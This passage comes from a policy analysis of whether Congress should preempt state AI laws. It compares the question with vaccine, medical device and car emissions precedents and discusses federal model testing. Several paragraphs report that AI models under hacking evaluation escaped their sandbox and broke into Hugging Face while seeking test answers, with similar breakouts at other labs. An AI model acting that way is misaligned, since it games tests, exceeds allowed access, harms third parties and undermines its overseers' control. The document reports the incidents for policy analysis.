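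In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending six vaccines for all children. A federal judge put the new schedule on hold in March, and the government appealed. In May an executive order directed the CDC to review the assessment behind the schedule and take lawful steps to update its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*.

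The schedule could affect the fund because the CDC must recommend a new vaccine for routine use in children before HHS can add it to the table. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) considers what would happen if Kennedy removed the flu vaccine because he decided it no longer qualified. People injured by a flu shot could then sue the manufacturer directly but could not claim from the fund. The manufacturer might still owe the tax, since only Congress can repeal it. It is unclear whether Kennedy has the power to remove a vaccine, but doing so for flu shots could affect many claims, because they account for about 40% of all petitions.

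Kennedy had not changed the table by October 2026, when he began a new effort to document health problems after vaccination. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reports that the effort includes a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS. Such payments could increase the number of reports even if harm did not increase.

### Conditions that made the exchange workable

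An injury table was practical because the program covered few products. It began with six vaccines and now covers 16, so experts can study each one and decide in advance which injuries to presume it caused. Nearly all children receive the main vaccines, and every state requires several for school. Millions of families therefore share the cost of a rare injury, which seems fair when the state requires the vaccination and other people benefit from it.

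Manufacturers sell vaccines in doses, which the government can easily tax and count. The count lets researchers compare injuries with use, which they often cannot do for medical devices. Between 2006 and 2024, manufacturers distributed about 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines in the United States. Petitions filed in those years had led to 11,050 awards, or about two per million doses. Public injury reports also let outsiders look for problems that the injury table does not yet include.

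In 2005, Congress granted similar immunity for vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, but without most of these features. A separate program handles injury claims for these products, including claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

| | Childhood vaccine program | Emergency program, for COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Yearly funding from Congress |
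| Who decides | Special masters | HHS staff |
| Injury table | Yes | No |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid | Not paid |
| Appeal to a court | Yes | No |
| Share of decided claims found eligible | About 50% | About 1.4% |

By March 2026 the emergency program had decided 6,827 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and found 95 eligible. Weaker claims may explain some of the gap, but the program also requires stronger proof and does not provide a lawyer to help people gather it. Most people whose claims it rejects cannot sue the manufacturer either.

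## How far this history carries over to AI

The history of drugs, devices, cars and vaccines is a better test of some arguments about a national AI rule than of others. Most of the cases were lawsuits over products a federal agency had examined. The AI dispute is mainly about state statutes, and developers can release a model without federal approval.

### Preemption has usually come with a federal rule

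*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment, looks at how Congress handled technologies such as nuclear power, air travel and genetically modified food. Congress usually displaced state law because conflicting rules threatened to split up a national industry, because one state was about to set policy for the whole country, or because the subject needed federal expertise. It typically replaced state rules with a federal one. The paper also cites a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. If courts applied that strictly, a bare moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 might not have survived.

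Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, reaches a similar conclusion. Every preemption measure he has found that was nearly as broad as the moratorium, such as the device law, came with extensive federal regulation. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a partial exception, because it barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" while cutting federal regulation of the same things. But Congress had decades of experience with air travel by then, and it left states free to regulate airport zoning, damage to luggage and much else.

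Bullock argues that nobody can tell early on which of a technology's problems the states should handle. Electricity first reached American homes in the 1880s, from generators no more than a few miles away. Congress put interstate wholesale power under a federal agency only in 1935, after companies had learned to send power over long distances. If Congress had banned state electricity laws in 1890, the job of licensing electricians would have fallen to the federal government.

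The device law shows that a preemption clause can be in force for years while most of the federal scheme remains unimplemented. A promise of federal AI regulation is therefore a weak reason to displace state law until the regulator has the staff and money to carry it out.

### The cost of many state laws

OpenAI and Meta have warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold back American innovation, according to the United States Studies Centre. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 but would prefer a consistent federal approach. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that SB 53 puts startups at a disadvantage, although the law's heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers.

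No one seems to have published figures on what developers spend to comply with the three frontier laws. Suppose a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue spends $3 million on one state's law, and each further state with a similar law adds $600,000 for extra forms and legal advice. Three states would cost it $4.2 million, or 0.8% of revenue, and fifty would cost $32.4 million, or 6.5%. The true figures could be very different, but the argument from cost depends on how many states pass laws and how much those laws differ.

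In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins judged that states had not created the feared chaos of conflicting rules. Most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow. Many banned AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and others only set up bodies to study AI. Bullock likewise thought that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers. The frontier laws have since added duties, but they mostly repeat one another. New York's decision to align its law with California's also weakened the argument that state laws form a patchwork, as MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had predicted.

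The history of car emissions shows how the argument could become stronger. Carmakers opposed California's limits in the early 1960s, then called for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits of their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California apply for waivers. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could manage two standards but not more, and that the best time for Congress to act is after conflicting laws begin to multiply but before states become attached to them.

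Bullock concedes there is a case for acting sooner, since early regulation can lock a new technology into a bad path. That worry about states is fair, but a federal ceiling can lock in a mistake for the whole country. Congress has never reversed *Riegel*, even though the drafters of the 1976 device law had apparently not thought about lawsuits.

### One state setting policy for everyone

Several Republican supporters of the moratorium argued that California and New York should not decide the nation's AI policy. Texans cannot vote for California's governor, but a strict California rule on training would probably shape the models they use.

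Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress should override an outlier state only if its rule is substantively flawed and likely to become the national standard. They base this on Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Most experts agreed that the food posed no added risk, and about half the states had similar measures pending. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that replaced it.

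Colorado's 2024 AI law never met that test, because no other state adopted it and Colorado later replaced it. The frontier laws have spread, but the duties they impose are fairly mild. Newsom's November 2026 plan is a better candidate, since it includes a cap on AI systems that automate AI research. If California enacted the cap, it could affect every American user. But there is no expert consensus that such a cap would be a mistake, whereas there was one about Vermont's labels.

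The Vermont case also led Fu and Phillips-Robins to expect that Congress would respond quickly if a state imposed unacceptable costs. Congress has since debated AI preemption for more than a year without passing anything. That may be because no state has yet gone too far. But if Congress is now less able to legislate, there is more reason to set a federal rule before an outlier state law passes, and also more reason to oppose one, because a bad federal limit on state law would be hard to fix.

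### Federal expertise and national security

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that the case for federal regulation is strongest for the development of general-purpose models and their most extreme risks. Few states could match the staffing of the FDA, which employs thousands of scientists, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Federal agencies can also use secret intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programs when they test a model.

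Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, makes a related argument for a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for success. He opposed SB 1047, the 2024 state bill that Newsom vetoed. The federal government already has some of the expertise such an institute would need. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that the Commerce Department's CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by the time all the major American developers had joined its voluntary program. Some developers gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that it could look for dangerous abilities.

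The medical cases support this argument when the agency has studied the problem, since it can consider patients who never appear before a jury. But the FDA went years without responding to Wyeth's revised Phenergan label, and it had too few staff to read its device reports. Expertise is a much weaker reason to displace state law on matters an agency has not examined than to defer to its considered decisions.

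National security is a good reason for the federal government to test models for their ability to help people hack or build weapons, but it does not justify ending state laws that protect whistleblowers or require developers to publish safety plans. A state law that forced developers to reveal how to exploit a serious flaw would conflict with national security, and Congress could displace that kind of law without displacing the others.

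Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn supporters of preemption that a single regulator can become a bottleneck. Critics have accused both the FDA and the nuclear regulator of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. Rogers's study of reclassified devices supports this concern, as it found that lighter federal review led to many more new products. Developers who ask Congress for a single rule may get one that is more burdensome than the state laws it replaces.

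### State experiments

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended laws that would produce evidence for later decisions, such as disclosure rules and a system for reporting harm. The existing evidence seemed thin, since major developers averaged 31% in a 2024 transparency index for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release.

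SB 53 followed much of this advice. Singer and colleagues hope that California's experience will give Congress real-world evidence. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation also approves of the law, but on the grounds that it leaves companies free to experiment by requiring disclosure instead of particular technical methods.

Other states copied SB 53 too quickly to have learned much from its results. New York enacted its law in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and Illinois followed six months after SB 53 took effect. Illinois did try something new by requiring outside audits. Congress likewise seems to have learned little from California's device approvals before displacing them.

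Letting states experiment also conflicts with avoiding a patchwork of laws. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, found that California had narrowed its reporting requirement for hacking incidents to those causing physical harm, while New York's bill then also covered potential harm. If New York had kept the broader rule, we could now compare the two. Bommasani and colleagues want states to try new policies while harmonizing them, but comparing state laws becomes less informative as the laws become more alike.

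### What state reporting has revealed so far

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that many people would have expected the law to cover. Some of its models, while being tested for hacking ability with their safety filters off, escaped an isolated computer system and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. OpenAI said the models were looking for the answers to the test.

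A state official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe, and some dangerously deceptive behavior by models. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that these did not trigger the law either.

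The public therefore learned about these incidents from the companies, the victims and reporters. Even when SB 53 requires a report, the report goes to the state, which will not start publishing anonymized summaries until 2027. At the August hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying. So far, little evidence supports the claim that state incident reports reveal harms the public would otherwise miss. The June 2026 federal draft might have done better, because it covered some near misses that caused no injury.

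California reacted within weeks, holding the hearing and opening an investigation through its attorney general. OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, he announced next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). It is too early to know whether any of this will work, but California reacted faster than the FDA, which took about 20 years to end its hidden reports on devices.

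Lawsuits might uncover what the reports left out. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breakout, but they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their investigation covered 18 days in June and July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. In the Vioxx litigation, patients' lawyers obtained documents about what the manufacturer knew and when. A state investigation or a suit by an affected company might obtain similar documents from OpenAI, unless federal law had displaced it.

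### A backstop for a weak federal regulator

Buzbee objected to ceilings mainly because they leave no one to correct a federal agency that is wrong, slow or too close to the companies it regulates. In November 2026 this became a practical question for AI. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, staff at CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were reporting informally to a White House office. The arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence.

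The story does not show that anyone changed a test result, and presidents normally direct the agencies under them. But people would have good reason to worry if the center became the only body able to regulate frontier AI, because a developer on good terms with the White House might expect gentler treatment than its rivals. The 2026 dispute over childhood vaccines shows that new political leadership can quickly change an expert federal agency's advice.

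In medicine, the more immediate problem is how little the federal government reviews. In *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*, Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026) point out that federal agencies examine only a fraction of the AI that affects patient care. In a 2023 survey, about two-thirds of physicians reported using medical AI. States have begun to regulate whether and how doctors may use it, and the article considers the merits of letting states experiment.

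Thomason and colleagues propose a national rule for health AI products. If Congress displaced state rules because the FDA regulates medical AI, products the agency does not review could end up with no specific rule. This is a strong objection to the plan, which would leave doctors' use of AI to the states but solve only part of the problem by doing so.

States can also make things worse when they second-guess a federal agency. Lawsuits drove Bendectin off the market although research did not support the claims against it. State law is most useful as a backstop when it addresses a risk that the federal agency ignored, and least useful when it overrules a careful federal decision on the basis of worse information.

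### Federal review of AI models in December 2026

The federal government tests frontier models before release only if developers agree. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval.

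CAISI's separate agreements with developers are also voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says they cover national security risks, with a focus on hacking and biological and chemical dangers. Neither program requires the government to check whether a chatbot encourages self-harm or an AI agent makes dangerous mistakes with prescriptions.

The public knows little about how the framework operates. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final, but Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) noted that officials had not disclosed the document, the tests or a starting date. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the document was still unpublished. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable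 evidence in place of "institutional faith".

The following table compares these programs with the FDA's premarket approval of devices.

| | Premarket approval for devices | Federal review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Required for devices in the highest-risk class that need full review | Voluntary |
| Risks reviewed | The device's safety and effectiveness | Mainly hacking and biological and chemical weapons |
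| Standard for release | "Reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness | None |
| Power to block a release | Yes | Not under these programs |
| Changes after release | Need FDA permission if they affect safety or effectiveness | No known duty to return for review |
| Public information | Most injury reports | Framework unpublished and hacking test classified |

The length of the review matters less than these differences. Seven testers working full time for 30 days could put in about 1,200 hours, the Supreme Court's figure for an average device approval. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, developers may feel they have to take part because refusing could harm their reputation or attract scrutiny. But developers who submit a model still do not have to pass a test.

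*Riegel* protected Medtronic because the FDA had judged its catheter safe and the company had to build it as approved. Today's federal AI programs neither judge a model safe nor require its developer to build it as approved. If Congress displaced state law because of these programs, developers would receive something like the protection of a fully reviewed device, even though their models had undergone a review that decides less than 510(k) clearance does. A law requiring federal approval, such as the MONITOR Act, would make the comparison with *Riegel* much closer.

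### Statutes instead of verdicts

Most of the measurements from medical products are about lawsuits, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if Congress displaced SB 53. Galasso and Luo found that companies delayed new devices during mass litigation, probably in part because a redesign could help the plaintiffs. A law that requires a published safety plan does not create that problem. It also gives developers a fixed duty in advance, so they do not have to guess what a jury will think years later.

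Statutes also lack some of the benefits of lawsuits. SB 53 does not compensate injured people or give their lawyers access to internal documents. A regulator may never enforce a statute, while injured people have their own reasons to sue. If Congress displaced the frontier laws but preserved tort claims, developers would still face lawsuits after an injury but would be free of most of the state duties that apply before one.

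The 1976 device law is the best comparison because Congress displaced actual state regulations, but it is also the case with the least evidence about results.

### Models that change after release

A drug's molecule stays the same for decades, but a developer can update its model every few weeks and other companies can connect it to new tools. If an agency tests a model in January and the developer improves its ability to use a web browser in March, some of the January results may no longer hold. Horvath found that companies could modify approved devices dozens of times and keep their protection from lawsuits. The same rule for AI would protect a developer from lawsuits over a version of its model that the agency had never seen, because the agency had tested an older one.

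In one respect, though, frequent updates make state duties easier to meet. Patients with Sprint Fidelis leads had to choose between keeping a faulty wire and having dangerous surgery to remove it. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can often correct it for every user at once, so a duty to fix a known danger is more reasonable for such a model than for an implant. That duty is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

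The speed of AI development also makes a long-lasting federal ceiling on state rules riskier. Bullock pointed out in November 2025 that ChatGPT had been public for less than three years. Bommasani and colleagues note that the United States took almost a decade to require seat belts in new cars after Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959, and argue that society has far less time to settle its rules for AI. This is a reason to legislate soon and to make the rules easy to change.

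### Harms that are hard to trace or too large to pay for

A patient usually knows which company made her pacemaker, but someone harmed by an AI product may not know which model it uses, or whether the model's developer, the company that built the product or another user is at fault. Hugging Face specializes in AI and detected and stopped the intrusion itself, yet days passed before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. A smaller victim might never have found out who was responsible.

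Tort law cannot put much pressure on AI developers if victims cannot identify them. Incident reports are therefore more important for AI than for most medical products, and preserving lawsuits would not by itself do much to deter harm. Developers could help by keeping records that let investigators trace an attack or a mistake to a particular model, and state or federal law could require them to do so.

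Liability also deters less when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion because it cannot pay more than it has. It would therefore reject a $2 billion safety measure that removed the risk, even though the measure would prevent $10 billion in expected harm.

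The case for precautions before release is therefore stronger for frontier AI than for most devices, but it does not settle which government should require them. Bommasani and colleagues observe that computing technologies cross borders more easily than pesticides or buildings, and that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. A lax state could expose its neighbors to danger, which is a good reason for a federal minimum but a much weaker reason to stop states from setting stricter rules.

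The airbag case also needs caution when applied to AI. The Department of Transportation let carmakers try different restraints so that it could learn from the results. That approach works when each failure does limited harm and investigators can count the failures. If a single event might kill thousands of people, regulators cannot wait for enough accidents to learn from, so they need evidence from tests and near misses.

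### Drafting choices that the cases suggest

A federal floor would let states go further if the national rule turned out to be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California had no systematic way to check whether companies were keeping their promises. If Congress had copied SB 53 as a ceiling that year, Illinois could not have added audits. A floor would create some duplicate work for developers. The best objection to it is that it lets the strictest large state decide how companies train models for everyone. Congress could respond with a narrow ceiling on training methods, or allow only one alternative to the federal standard, as it did for car emissions. But California would be the obvious state to write that alternative, which many supporters of preemption want to prevent.

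An expiry date limits the damage if a ceiling proves to be a mistake. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long and suggests that two might let Congress and the states keep learning from each other. One drawback is that developers would have to plan for state laws that might return. A stronger objection is that Congress may keep renewing a temporary ban. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Congress could make renewal harder by requiring a public study of the ceiling's effects first. It should also avoid letting the federal duties expire with the ceiling, as they would have under the June 2026 draft.

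Congress could add a process for exempting state rules, but states may gain little from it. Under the device law, the FDA refused most of California's requests for exemptions. An AI law could instead let a state rule stand unless the federal agency found within 90 days that it conflicted with a specific federal requirement, and let the state appeal that finding in court. The agency would need staff for these reviews, and developers would face months of uncertainty about each new state law. Supporters of uniform national rules could fairly object that this default might leave nearly every state rule in place.

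A savings clause for lawsuits would keep compensation and discovery available. It needs careful wording, because Honda won *Geier* despite such a clause. Congress could state that neither the law nor any agency decision under it preempts tort claims, expressly or by implication. Developers would then still face juries in every state, and mass litigation could delay safer versions of their products. The best objection is that suits over vaccines and Bendectin raised prices or drove useful products off the market, often over harm the products had not caused. Congress might reduce that danger by letting the agency bar particular kinds of suits in advance, after publishing its reasons and hearing from the states, much as Justice Stevens proposed for airbags.

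Public incident data would help whichever government regulates AI. Bommasani and colleagues expect that regulators could often act on incident reports with powers they already have. The data should include how much people use each model so that researchers can calculate rates of harm, which they often could not do for devices. Publication takes work, and some details would have to stay secret until developers had fixed the flaws involved. The most serious objection is that companies may report less if lawyers can read the reports. Penalties for failing to report and protection for whistleblowers would probably reduce that risk.

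Finally, Congress could preempt state law only on risks that the federal government has reviewed. This resembles Bullock's advice to match the scope of preemption to the scope of federal policy. A federal whistleblower law, for example, would displace state whistleblower laws and nothing else. If an agency had tested a model's hacking ability and set conditions for its release, a state could not impose different conditions on that risk, but it could still regulate the model's conversations with children. Each federal decision should specify the version of the model, the risks considered and the date when the decision lapses. Otherwise courts could spend years working out what the agency meant, as they did with Fosamax.

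Under this rule, developers would face different state laws on every risk the agency had not addressed, which would give them a reason to support a well-funded regulator. They would also have a reason to press the agency to list as many risks as possible after only a brief look at each. Courts would struggle to detect such cursory reviews if the tests were classified, so the rule would work best for risks the agency can discuss in public.
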